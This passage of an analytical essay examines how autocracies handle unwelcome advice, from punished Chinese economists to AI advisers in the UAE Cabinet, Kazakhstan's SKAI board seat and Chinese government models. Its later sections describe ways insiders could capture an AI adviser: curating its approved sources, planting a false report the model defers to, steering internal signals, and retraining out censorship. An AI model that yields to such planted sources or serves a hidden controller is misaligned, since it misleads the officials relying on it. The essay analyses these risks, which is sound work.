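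Because of the remark about Xi's death, we cannot know whether the economic criticism alone would have ended Zhu's career. But he was writing to a private group, and the party's 1980 principles banned members from spreading dissenting views among the public. In 2015 the party added to its disciplinary code the broader offence of improperly discussing the central leadership's major policies. Replacing Zhu's superiors also gave the heads of other institutes a reason to watch what their own staff wrote.

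Gao Shanwen, chief economist at the state-owned brokerage SDIC Securities, was more specific and more public. At a forum in Washington in December 2024, he said that nobody knew China's true growth rate. He guessed that it had averaged about 2 percent over the previous two or three years, while the official figure was close to 5 percent. Over three years, a gap of that size would lead official figures to overstate the size of the economy by about 9 percent. In January 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi was furious and had ordered an investigation, and that the authorities had barred Gao from speaking in public for an unspecified period.

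In the same weeks, internet platforms blocked the social media accounts of Gao and of Fu Peng, chief economist at another brokerage, who had spoken about weak demand at a private event for a bank's clients. The industry's official association then told brokerages to make sure their chief economists helped raise investors' confidence, and to dismiss those who repeatedly caused trouble with inappropriate comments.

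Officials also changed the figures that analysts work with. The National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after it reached a record 21.3 percent. When publication resumed the following January, the bureau had excluded students from the count, and the rate for December was 14.9 percent. The new definition is defensible, because a student looking for a weekend job is not in the same position as a jobless graduate. But analysts could no longer compare the rate with earlier years, at a time when the comparison would have most embarrassed the government.

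The party has punished senior economic officials since then. The October 2026 plenum confirmed the expulsion of Yi Huiman, the former head of the securities regulator. Li Yunze, who until recently ran the agency that supervises banks and insurers, lost his party posts but not his membership. Nothing published suggests that either man was punished for his advice, so their cases belong with the wider purge rather than with those of Zhu and Gao.

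### A thousand yes-men

No insider is known to have defended Zhu or Gao. This is weak evidence that nobody did, since a private appeal to Xi would probably leave no trace, but neither man recovered his public role in the following months.

An earlier case suggests that an insider's protection may have softened the party's punishment of a critic. Ren Zhiqiang, a retired head of a state-owned property company, was an outspoken party member and an old friend of Wang Qishan, who sat on the Standing Committee and ran the discipline commission. In February 2016 Ren criticized Xi for demanding that state media serve the party. Official websites denounced him, and censors closed his social media account, which had tens of millions of followers. On 1 March the discipline commission's website posted an essay whose title was an ancient saying that a thousand yes-men are worth less than one honest adviser.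 The essay did not mention Ren, and nobody outside the commission knows whether Wang approved it, but many readers took it as a defence of his friend. The party put Ren on probation for a year and let him keep his membership.

By 2020 Wang had left the Standing Committee and held the largely ceremonial post of vice-president. That March Ren circulated an essay on Xi's handling of the COVID-19 outbreak that described Xi, without naming him, as a naked clown who insisted on being emperor. In September a court sentenced Ren to 18 years in prison for corruption. In early October investigators announced a case against one of Wang's longtime aides.

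Ren's language was far more insulting in 2020 than in 2016, which would by itself explain a harsher punishment. But Wang's position had also changed in a way that power-sharing theory predicts would matter. In 2016 he controlled the body that investigates party members, including those who might have wanted to expel Ren, but by 2020 he controlled nothing that Xi needed. Even in 2016, any protection came from a personal friendship and would not have covered an economist Wang had never met.

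### Bad news that still reached Xi

The best evidence that Xi hears some bad news is the end of zero-COVID, the policy of suppressing every outbreak with mass testing, lockdowns and closed borders. Xi had closely identified himself with the policy, and in May 2022 the Standing Committee promised to fight any words or actions that questioned it. A few weeks earlier, Zhong Nanshan, China's best-known respiratory doctor, had co-written an editorial warning that the country could not sustain the policy in the long run. The Chinese version soon disappeared from the internet.

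Some warnings got through. In May 2022 Li Keqiang told more than 100,000 officials by video link that in some respects the economy faced greater difficulties than in 2020. He kept to the economy and did not publicly question the zero-Covid policy, but as premier he could give the bad news to an audience that no economist could have assembled. That autumn Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, whose factories assemble most of the world's iPhones, wrote to Chinese leaders that the controls threatened the country's place in global supply chains. Gou could move production abroad, so he had the kind of leverage that Meng and colleagues attribute to owners of movable wealth. According to the Wall Street Journal, health officials and government advisers used his letter to argue for a faster reopening.

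In late November, protests spread across several cities after a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, where residents had lived under lockdown for months. Some demonstrators in Shanghai called on Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

Xi can therefore reverse a policy he cares about. But by December the virus was spreading faster than officials could trace it, and local governments were running out of money for tests. He did not need an independent adviser to learn of these problems, and nothing suggests that the Standing Committee, whose other members he had chosen six weeks earlier, forced him to act.

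The information also came too late to be of much use. By the end of November only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster, although the government had had months to vaccinate them. Xiao and colleagues estimated in a 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open* that there were about 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the two months after the reopening. Their range was wide, from roughly 0.7 million to 4.4 million, but even the low end is well above the official count of deaths in hospital, which was below 100,000.

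Economists can still propose remedies for problems that the leadership has not fully admitted. On 21 September 2024 Liu Shijin, a former deputy head of the State Council's own research centre, publicly called for at least 10 trillion yuan of government spending to revive the economy. Within a week the central bank had announced interest rate cuts and the Politburo had promised to stop the fall in the property market. The leaders must have been preparing these measures already, so Liu may not have influenced them, but nobody is known to have punished him for his proposal. Less than three months later Gao spoke about the same slump, but he told an audience in Washington that the government's published growth figures were wrong.

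## AI advisers already at work in the Emirates, Kazakhstan and China

Gao Shanwen lost his public platform after he questioned China's growth figures. An AI system has no career to lose. Several authoritarian governments have begun to use AI for analysis that economists, lawyers and auditors used to do without it. In September 2025 Kazakhstan gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, which owns stakes in the country's largest state companies. A year later the United Arab Emirates approved an AI Advisor for its Cabinet. Chinese ministries and local governments are installing large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write documents. National guidelines list decision support among the models' uses.

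Official announcements mostly describe what these systems are supposed to do. Whether a system could deliver unwelcome findings depends on who appoints it, who chooses its sources, who sees its output and who can change it. The best evidence of independence would be output that openly contradicted the leadership.

| | Cabinet AI Advisor, Emirates | SKAI, Kazakhstan | Government models, China |
|---|---|---|---|
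| Who appoints it | The Cabinet | The government, as the fund's only shareholder | Ministries and local governments, under national guidelines |
| Who chooses its sources | Not disclosed | The fund and the companies it owns | Developers, under content rules, then the agency that installs the model |
| Who sees its output | The Cabinet and a ministerial council | The board | Officials in the agency |
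| Who can change it | Not disclosed | The staff who configure it; the government can also end its term | The developer, the agency and the regulators |
| Public contradictions | None known | None known, and no individual votes published | None known from models inside government |

### The Emirates: a federation of ruling families

The Emirates are a federation of seven small hereditary monarchies. Their rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, which elects one of them president. By custom the president is the ruler of Abu Dhabi, from the Al Nahyan family, and the prime minister is the ruler of Dubai, from the Al Maktoum family. For important decisions, the constitution requires five of the seven votes, including Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's.

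Dubai can therefore formally block Abu Dhabi, which is a form of institutional power sharing, but Abu Dhabi is much stronger in practice because it has most of the country's oil. It provided Dubai with $10 billion in December 2009, when one of Dubai's state companies could not pay its debts. Nobody outside the ruling families has comparable power over the government. The country has no political parties, and its parliament, the Federal National Council, can only advise.

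Members of these families also run the main AI bodies. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice-president and the president's brother, chairs the federal council that supervises AI in government. Another brother, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the national security adviser. He chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council as well as G42, the country's leading AI company. Omar Al Olama, minister of state for AI since 2017, belongs to neither ruling family.

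In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid of Dubai, announced on X that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* reports that the system would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse their decisions immediately and give technical advice.

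On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes it as 32 specialized AI advisers that estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with practice abroad and make recommendations. The announcement does not say whether this is the system promised for January or a new one, or how many boards have received an AI member.

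A ministry's proposal can go to the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which Mansour chairs. The council reviews it and makes a recommendation to the Cabinet, which decides. The council, called the Ministerial Development Council until 2026, also supervises the spread of AI across the federal government, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. Within two years, the government wants to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which carries out several steps of a task without waiting for a new instruction at each one.

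The Advisor works for both the council and the Cabinet. The government has not explained whether ministers receive the Advisor's original analysis or only the council's summary. Ministers could see whether Mansour's council had ignored a warning only if they received the original.

The Advisor draws its recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources". Such a list is useful because it keeps confidential papers away from outside services and stops the software from relying on any web page it finds. But whoever approves the list can also limit what the Advisor is able to find. Suppose a minister proposes a housing programme and the list includes the ministry's own cost forecast but not the auditors' reports on earlier programmes that ran over budget. The Advisor's cost estimate will be too low even though nobody has altered the software, and ministers will have trouble noticing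 the omission unless they can see the list. The September announcement does not name the person or office that approves the sources.

The ministers are a better audience for independent advice than a ruler alone. The September meeting included Mansour and another of the president's brothers, Sheikh Saif bin Zayed, as well as two sons of the prime minister, so members of both families could in principle read the same unwelcome estimate. In Boix and Svolik's model, sharing information makes it easier for insiders to hold a ruler to a bargain. But under the system's rules, whatever comes before the Cabinet is confidential, so the public and the Federal National Council would probably not learn of a disagreement.

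The Cabinet also approved a separate system that uses agentic AI and the Advisor to help issue Cabinet decisions, and Sheikh Mohammed said the Advisor would follow up on how officials carry decisions out. This could save a good deal of time, but it also means that one system may help to assess a policy, issue the decision and monitor the results. If its sources omit the cost overruns when it assesses the policy, they could be missing again when it checks whether the programme has succeeded.

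The government planned to review its agencies' progress with AI at its annual meetings on 8 to 10 November 2026. No recommendation from the Advisor has become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever advised against a project that a member of either family wanted. The Cabinet approved the system only two months before the meetings, so the lack of a record is not strong evidence against it.

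An older Emirati example shows how close an AI adviser can be to the people it advises. In 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, gave a non-voting board seat to an AI observer called Aiden Insight. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) describes how it follows board discussions and offers analysis and recommendations in real time. Tahnoun chairs both IHC and G42, the company that developed the observer.

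### Kazakhstan: a seat on the board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds the state's stakes in oil, gas, uranium, railway and telecommunications companies. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) puts its assets at $96 billion. The government is the only shareholder and chooses the board. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, who owes his post to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, chairs the board.

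On 25 September 2025 the government removed Kanat Sharlapayev, Tokayev's economic aide, from the board of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna. *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), a notice from the Kazakh stock exchange (KASE), records that this left six directors. The next day the government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board.

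The dates suggest that SKAI replaced the president's man on the board, but the president's staff were soon back. In December the government elected Yerbolat Dossayev, deputy head of the presidential administration, to the board. Tokayev dismissed him as deputy head in March 2026, and he lost his board seat too. In April the government gave a seat to Nurlan Baibazarov, who now held Sharlapayev's old job as economic aide. Board members can evidently lose their seats when they lose the president's favour, and the shareholder that elected SKAI can also end its term.

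### How independent is SKAI?

Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. In corporate law, an independent director has no ties to the company or its owners that might influence a vote. Ospanov reports that the fund's notice to the stock exchange used the same title. However, the fund's later list, *Board of Directors*, names four independent directors, all human, and calls SKAI simply a member.

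SKAI would have difficulty meeting the usual test because it runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. The fund's rules bar directors from voting on matters in which they have a conflict of interest. A human director who depended on Kazakhtelecom for a salary would presumably have to abstain from a vote on the company. The fund has not explained how the rule applies to SKAI, which depends on Kazakhtelecom for electricity and processors.

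The fund's audit committee consists only of independent directors. In 2025 it considered 51 matters, including the accounts, internal controls and the work of the auditors. SKAI is not on this committee or any other, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. In 2023 Kazakhstan's state auditor, the Supreme Audit Chamber, refused a permanent place on another of the fund's committees because taking part in the fund's internal work would create a conflict of interest when it audited the fund.

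SKAI's legal right to be a director is also doubtful. Ospanov, a lawyer, points out that Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person, meaning a human being, to sit on a board. Replying to an association of minority shareholders, the fund cited a different law, under which the board consists of a chairman and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov answers that this provision covers who elects the directors but not who is eligible. In May 2026 the stock exchange nevertheless announced that the board consisted of "eight people", including SKAI (KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026)).

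The law also forbids directors to delegate their work, but people must upload SKAI's papers, configure it and sign any postal ballot for it. The fund's attendance figures suggest that someone has signed such a ballot. The board held 21 meetings in 2025, five in person and the rest by absentee voting. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings for which it was eligible. Because only five meetings were in person, at least one of those six must have been an absentee vote, in which members normally send in ballots. The fund has not said who completed SKAI's ballot.

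SKAI's vote would rarely matter. The board decides by simple majority, so when it had seven directors, from late September until 20 December 2025, SKAI could change the result only if the six humans split three to three. The fund has not published how individual members voted, so outsiders cannot tell whether SKAI ever voted against the prime minister or changed a result.

In Fergana News, a Central Asian news site, the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko stresses that SKAI has only one vote and that people write the prompts that instruct it. He expects those prompts to remain secret. IT specialists the site interviewed called the appointment a publicity stunt, though one thought that well-organized training data could make SKAI useful.

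### What SKAI has told the board

SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025, under what Khodjayev (2025), in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*, called a testing regime. The fund's account of the meeting, Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), is dated 17 October. Prime Minister Bektenov reminded the directors of his instructions to support Kazakh manufacturers. SKAI's contribution then showed that the fund was doing this very well, with purchases from domestic producers up 75 percent in a year, from 411 billion tenge to 721 billion, according to Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. SKAI also forecast that the fund would far exceed its procurement plan for the year.

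A good auditor would have questioned the published figures. The number of contracts rose from 414 to 7,227, while the number of suppliers fell from 516 to 497. The average contract value therefore fell from about 1 billion tenge to about 100 million. The figures also show fewer contracts than suppliers in the earlier year. One of the numbers may be a misprint, or the fund may have changed what it counts as a contract. The official account contains no explanation and no record of any person or AI system raising the matter.

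People choose most of what goes into SKAI, although the government says that its accuracy and independence reduce the influence of human factors. The fund has uploaded its board documents from 2008 onwards, along with laws and regulations. It is also building a platform, SKAI Data, that shows its companies' production and financial figures in real time. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* lists four companies already connected, including the national oil and gas companies, and the fund plans to add the others during 2026. The companies that the board supervises therefore supply much of the evidence about their own performance.

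On 12 November 2026 the National Security Committee, Kazakhstan's domestic intelligence service, announced that it had detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive, on suspicion of corruption (Radio Azattyk, 2026). Two days later a court ordered him held in custody, and the newspaper Vremya (2026) reported that investigators had not disclosed details of the case. Zhakupov had presented SKAI as a "quantum leap" a year earlier, but nothing published connects it with the allegations, which remain unproven.

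Tokayev's criticism of the fund on 1 December is more useful for judging the advice its board received. Kemelova reports that he complained of bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards, and said that 57 percent of the fund's non-competitive purchases came from deals between its own companies. The fund wrote the rules for these purchases, made the purchases and checked that they complied. According to Ak Zhaiyk (2026), a newspaper in western Kazakhstan, Tokayev said the Supreme Audit Chamber had found that when the fund missed a target, it removed the target from its development plan.

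This practice makes it hard to trust a report that a plan has been met or exceeded. At a board meeting earlier in 2026, Zhakupov reported that revenue for January to July was 5 percent above target and net profit 4 percent above it (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting*). Nothing suggests that the fund altered those two targets. But suppose a plan lists ten factories, and the fund builds seven and deletes the three that fall behind schedule. A system asked to compare the fund's performance with its current plan would report that every planned factory had been built.

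SKAI might be good at exposing this trick because it has board documents going back to 2008. A director could ask it to compare each year's plan with the one before and list every target that vanished, and no human adviser would have to take the risk of pointing them out. This works only if somebody asks and the directors see the full answer. No public account mentions such a request, and the auditors, not SKAI, were credited with revealing the missing targets.

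The auditors' finding was also less dangerous than it may appear, because it embarrassed the fund's managers at a time when Tokayev wanted to reform the fund, and so did not contradict him. Still, it shows that the existing audit body could report something the managers would have preferred to hide. Parliament had been less able to do so. According to Tokayev, the fund's leaders obtained a law 15 years ago that barred deputies from even asking about its activities, arguing that questions could harm its credit rating.

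Samruk-Kazyna reports that it already runs more than 35 AI agents for work such as procurement and legal support, and that it aims to make up to 70 percent of decisions with AI support within two years. In September 2026, *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, still described SKAI as a voting director that appears at meetings as a smiling young woman on a screen. Tokayev has ordered a review of the fund's management by the end of March 2027.

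### China: which models the government may use, and for what

China's central government encourages officials at every level to use language models, but no single AI adviser has a title and a seat. The government regulates both the models and their uses. In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission issued guidelines for large models in government. The commission succeeded the planning body where Wang Jian worked when he proposed his export strategy in 1987.

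The guidelines describe 13 typical uses, from answering citizens' questions to drafting official documents. One group, decision support, includes disaster warnings, emergency response and policy evaluation. The guidelines give models only a supporting role and warn officials about hallucinations (confident statements that a model has made up). Under the guidelines, departments are to keep secret and sensitive information out of systems not cleared to handle it. Counties and smaller units should generally use models that higher levels of government have installed instead of building their own.

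The last rule saves money, since thousands of counties would otherwise pay for similar systems. It also moves control up the hierarchy. If a province runs the model, a county official who wants to document a local shortage may depend on software and data managed by superiors. Those superiors could change the system without issuing an order to the county.

The best-documented uses so far are clerical. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "digital employees" based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They check the format of documents, proofread and route residents' requests to the right department. A human "guardian" supervises each one, so officials have someone to hold responsible for mistakes. But a guardian who expects to be blamed for embarrassing answers also has a reason to prevent them.

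There is much less public evidence about policy evaluation. A model that assesses disaster warnings can be useful to everyone, because the warnings can eventually be checked against what happened. Evaluating a policy closely associated with the ruler is riskier. By May 2022, for example, China's Standing Committee had promised to fight anyone who questioned zero-COVID. An honest assessment of the policy would have needed figures on vaccination, deaths and the cost of lockdowns, and an official choosing the data for a model's assessment would have faced much the same danger as a human adviser.

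### China: how the content rules work

In China, political control of an AI model begins before a ministry installs it. The Cyberspace Administration is both a state regulator and the office of a party commission on internet policy that Xi chairs. In 2023, it issued interim measures for generative AI with six other bodies, including the police and broadcasting authorities. Under these measures, services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that encourages the overthrow of the socialist system. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

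A technical standard published in 2024 explains how to do much of this. Before collecting training data from a source, a developer should sample it, and should not use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules. The developer must also keep one set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of those from the first set and no more than 5 percent of those from the second.

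That means refusing at least 285 of the 300 questions in the first group and at most 15 of the 300 in the second. The second group must include questions on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so to pass, a company has to train its model to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject altogether. This matters for advice because an official who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, but may not notice what a smooth answer leaves out.

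In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials from the Cyberspace Administration were testing models at large technology companies and start-ups, asking many questions about politically sensitive subjects and Xi. An employee of one company said its model failed at first for unclear reasons and needed months of adjustment to pass.

Outside tests confirm that the rules affect how Chinese models respond. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a research organization that gets much of its funding from the Australian government, published *The Party's AI* in December 2025. Previous work had mostly examined censorship of text, so ASPI tested the models with 200 images likely to trigger censorship. It found controls at several layers, including the models themselves and the services through which people use them. An official therefore could not remove all of the censorship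 just by running a model on a different company's servers.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported two months earlier that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. Both organizations belong to or depend on governments that regard China as a rival, but their results match the behaviour that China's published rules require.

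Neither test covered models inside the Chinese government or measured whether a model reports economic data honestly. A model that refuses to describe a photograph of the 1989 protests might still forecast a grain harvest accurately. The 2023 measures exempt organizations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not apply directly to a ministry's internal system. But a ministry would probably start with a commercial model that had already gone through the tests, and might unintentionally inherit its behavior.

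An owner with access to a model's internal settings can also undo some of this training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained further to answer questions about roughly 300 topics that the Chinese authorities censor. China's leaders could order similar versions for themselves while everyone below them used the censored ones, though no published evidence shows that they have. If they did, officials and other insiders would have no easy way to find out what advice the leaders were getting from their version.

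In May 2024 the Financial Times reported that a research institute under China's Cyberspace Administration had developed an AI model based partly on Xi Jinping Thought, the official name for Xi's political doctrine. The doctrine made up one of seven collections of source material, and most of the rest concerned internet policy and technology. The institute was using the model internally to answer questions, write reports, and summarize and translate documents.

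Such a model could help an official check whether a draft follows the party's current language. But if its main standard is what Xi has already said, it would be poor at assessing whether the policy works. It doesn't have to guess the boss's opinion, as Prendergast's employee did, because it has a record of what Xi has said. The reports describe it as a tool for researchers and do not suggest that Xi himself takes its advice.

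## Whether insiders would defend an honest AI adviser or take control of it

No AI adviser is known to have contradicted the ruler it serves, so nobody has yet seen insiders choose between protecting one and taking it over. The cases of Peng Dehuai, Ogarkov and Humeres involved people, and an AI system differs from a person in ways that help both insiders who want to protect it and those who want to control it. Rival ministries can each run a copy and compare results, which makes the system easier to check. But someone with access can also change it overnight, without a dismissal or arrest that would reveal the change.

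### A source that no faction controls

According to research that Egorov and Sonin cite, many autocracies are closer to a balance between factions that cannot defeat each other than to one-man rule. Each faction distrusts the others' figures. The finance ministry suspects the generals of padding their budget requests, and the generals suspect the ministry of hiding money. Each faction would most like to control the figures itself, but if three equal factions fought for control, each would have only a one-in-three chance of winning and would otherwise have to rely on a rival's numbers. A neutral source may therefore be everyone's second choice, much as Chile's commanders accepted a comptroller whom none of them commanded. Its figures would also help insiders catch a ruler who falsely reports a bad year and keeps the money, as in Boix and Svolik's model.

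Factions can share an AI adviser more easily than a statistician. A ruling council could approve one version of the software, give every faction a copy, and require officials to publish the data behind each forecast to the council. The army's technicians could run their own copy on the same crop samples and rainfall records. If the official forecast is 25 million tonnes and theirs is 18 million, someone has changed either the software or the data. Language models' answers vary slightly between runs, so the technicians would need to compare many runs. Human forecasters can also check one another, but they work more slowly and know whose forecast they are contradicting.

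Copies might also make it safer to object. At Lushan, anyone who defended Peng looked like a member of his clique. A minister who asks why the forecast differs from the council's copy is defending a procedure and doesn't have to vouch for anyone's loyalty. The ruler may still resent the question, especially if he ordered the change. This protection also requires rivals to hold separate copies, and the governments of the Emirates, Kazakhstan and China have not announced any such arrangement.

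### How to capture an AI adviser

An insider can manipulate an AI adviser by choosing its training data, writing its instructions, approving its sources or deciding who may question it. Recent experiments suggest that controlling its sources is particularly effective.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then asked again with a note attributing a particular wrong answer to a verified source. In seven of the models, the note turned between 45 and 88 percent of the correct answers into wrong ones. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, resisted it. In most models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user claiming to be an expert.

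Deference to users and deference to sources also seem to be partly separate inside the models. In three of them, suppressing the internal signal linked to sources reduced agreement with a wrong source by about 65 to 80 percentage points, while suppressing the signal linked to users reduced it much less. So a company can train a model to contradict its user and still leave it likely to accept false documents. An insider could try to mislead a ruler who uses such a model by adding one false report to the approved list, without changing the software. Trivia questions are simpler than policy questions, for which a model would normally have several documents to compare. But a model has often learned the answer to a trivia question in training, whereas it cannot have learned this year's oil revenue.

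Someone with access to a model's internal workings can mislead it without a false document. Kumar and Chopra added an artificial version of the source signal to questions that contained no note. This turned 59 percent of correct answers into wrong ones in the most susceptible model, though it had no reliable effect in another. Removing the signal made most of the models less easy to mislead, with no detectable change in their scores on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. That edit was an improvement, but it shows that standard tests may not detect a change in how much a model relies on its sources.

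Local officials in China have already taken control of a simpler automated system. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine them to home. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, recount that during a run on rural banks in Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. The depositors found out at once because they could see the colour on their own phones, whereas a minister reading a doctored forecast would have no such warning.

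An insider who took control of an AI adviser would be wise to leave some of its advice accurate. In Egorov and Sonin's model of censorship, a ruler persuades the public most effectively by mixing truth with falsehood. The same arithmetic applies to a finance minister who controls the software that recommends projects to a council. Suppose 30 percent of projects are good, and the council will approve any project that is at least as likely to be good as bad. An honest adviser would recommend only the good 30 percent. The minister could set the software to recommend every good project and three-sevenths of the bad ones. It would then recommend 60 percent of all projects, and half of those would be good, so the council would have no reason to ignore the advice even if it knew the software was biased.

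This works only if the minister keeps to the proportion. If the other members think he is more than 43 percent likely to step in and push a bad project through regardless, they do best to ignore all the recommendations. The minister can pressure an economist who works for him whenever he wants a project approved. Software with fixed settings might keep to the proportion more reliably, which would make a captured AI more persuasive than a captured person.

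Honest reports can also threaten insiders. A system that can read every state payment may find the money the ruler took, but also the contracts that went to the finance minister's cousin. Each insider may want the adviser to report honestly on everyone else. If they all obtain exemptions for their own ministries, it will have little left to report.

### Three factions and three audiences

An example shows how these motives compete. A ruler governs with a council of three factions: the finance ministry, the army and the security service. An AI adviser estimates the state oil company's revenue. The ruler has been taking some of that revenue and wants to change the adviser's settings to hide the missing money. The numbers, which are invented for illustration, measure what each faction gains or loses compared with letting the ruler make this change.

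A faction that confronts the ruler pays a cost of 4, and one confrontation is enough to stop him. Alternatively, a faction can offer to run the adviser for him. It hides his withdrawals, so he has no reason to object, and slants the rest of the estimate in its own favour. It gains 8 if nobody finds out and loses 12 if the others do. If *q* is the chance of discovery, the expected gain from capture is

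8(1 − *q*) − 12*q* = 8 − 20*q*.

| Who sees the estimate | Value of an honest estimate to finance / army / security | Finance's net gain from confronting the ruler | Chance that others discover a capture | Expected gain from capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler only | 1 / 1 / 1 | −3 | 10% | 6 |
| The council | 6 / 3 / 3 | 2 | 50% | −2 |
| The public | 1 / −1 / −3 | −3 | 70% | −6 |

If only the ruler sees the adviser's estimate, an honest estimate benefits the factions only by slightly improving his decisions. None of them will accept a loss of 4 to protect a benefit of 1. But each has a reason to take control of the adviser, because the faction in control can tell the ruler whatever suits it and nobody else can check.

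If the council sees the estimate, an honest one is worth 6 to the finance ministry, which has to balance the budget. The ministry confronts the ruler, for a net gain of 2. The army and the security service would each lose 1 by confronting him, so they do nothing and still get an honest estimate, which is worth 3 to each of them. No faction benefits from taking control of the adviser, because the other two have an even chance of noticing.

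Publishing the figures exposes the factions' own thefts, and the army and the security service would now prefer a false estimate even if an honest one did them no harm. No faction defends the adviser, so the ruler makes his change unopposed. No faction tries to take control of the adviser either, because foreign banks and journalists can compare its figures with other evidence.

The adviser can become less safe when more factions value it. Suppose the army and the security service also come to value an honest council estimate at 6. The three factions now face a volunteer's dilemma, in which each would rather let another confront the ruler. Each does so only about 18 percent of the time, and there is a 54 percent chance that nobody does, whereas finance always acted when it alone valued the estimate. It would help to require all three factions to consent to any change in the adviser's settings,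 as Chile's laws required the consent of every commander. A faction could then stop the ruler by withholding consent instead of starting a fight.

The result also depends heavily on the 50 percent chance of discovery. The other two factions together have about that chance if each has about a 30 percent chance of noticing a false estimate and they check separately. If both rely on the same technicians or the same list of sources, they will probably miss the same errors, and the chance falls back towards 30 percent. At 30 percent, capturing the adviser is worth 2, the same as finance gains by defending it, after subtracting what finance loses by confronting the ruler. At 20 percent, capture is worth 4, which is more than any faction gains when finance defends the adviser (2 for finance and 3 for each of the others), so all three would rather compete to control it. They would do so even though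 they all still read every report, so sending advice to a council protects it only if the members have separate ways of checking it.

### When the ruler wants the figures published

In the example no faction defends a public adviser, but the ruler himself sometimes has reason to. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2019), in *Why Do Autocrats Disclose?*, explain why a ruler might publish economic data that help citizens organize against him. People are more likely to protest when they know that everyone else has seen the same bad figures, and when they can see insiders fighting each other. Insiders who overthrow a ruler in a well-informed country therefore risk losing everything to a popular uprising, and the ruler can use that danger to deter them.

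Their model, which the manuscript *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018) sets out in full, divides the regime's income between the ruler, who takes a share λ, and the rival insiders, who get the rest. If the insiders remove him, they take the larger share, but they lose the benefits of working together, which multiply everyone's income by *r*. The public overthrows the regime with probability *p*, which rises as the ruler publishes more. After a coup that probability is ω (omega) times as high. The insiders stay loyal if

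(1 − *p*)(1 − λ)*r* ≥ (1 − ω*p*)λ.

Suppose the ruler takes 60 percent and *r* is 1.2. Without any risk of an uprising, loyalty is worth 0.48 to the insiders and a coup is worth 0.60, so they stage a coup. If a coup doubles the risk of an uprising, the ruler has to publish enough to raise *p* to about 17 percent before the insiders prefer loyalty. If a coup triples the risk, 9 percent is enough. A ruler whose removal would endanger the regime can therefore publish less.

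To test this, Hollyer and colleagues measured disclosure by which of 240 economic variables each government reported to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010. Among autocrats, an increase of one standard deviation in disclosure was associated with a 35 to 40 percent lower risk of a coup, though the margin of error was wide, ranging from 3 to 58 percent lower in one version of the analysis. The estimated risk in a ruler's first year was about 3.25 percent with little disclosure and 1.75 percent with a lot. The main analysis covered 89 rulers, 36 of whom fell to coups, so a few unusual countries could affect the result. Governments able to compile good statistics may also be better at preventing coups, although the analysis controls for national income.

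In earlier work, however, the same three researchers found that an equal increase in disclosure was associated with a 38 to 61 percent higher risk that the regime would give way to democracy. Rulers who have little to fear from insiders have no reason to accept that risk, and personalist and long-established autocrats do disclose less.

If an AI adviser's reports were public, the ruler might therefore protect it and the insiders oppose it, which reverses the usual argument about power sharing. He would protect it only while he needed to frighten his colleagues. Insiders would do better to press for reports that only the council sees, with every member included. These would give them the shared facts of Boix and Svolik's model without helping the public overthrow both the ruler and the insiders.

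### Does an adviser without ambitions frighten the ruler less?

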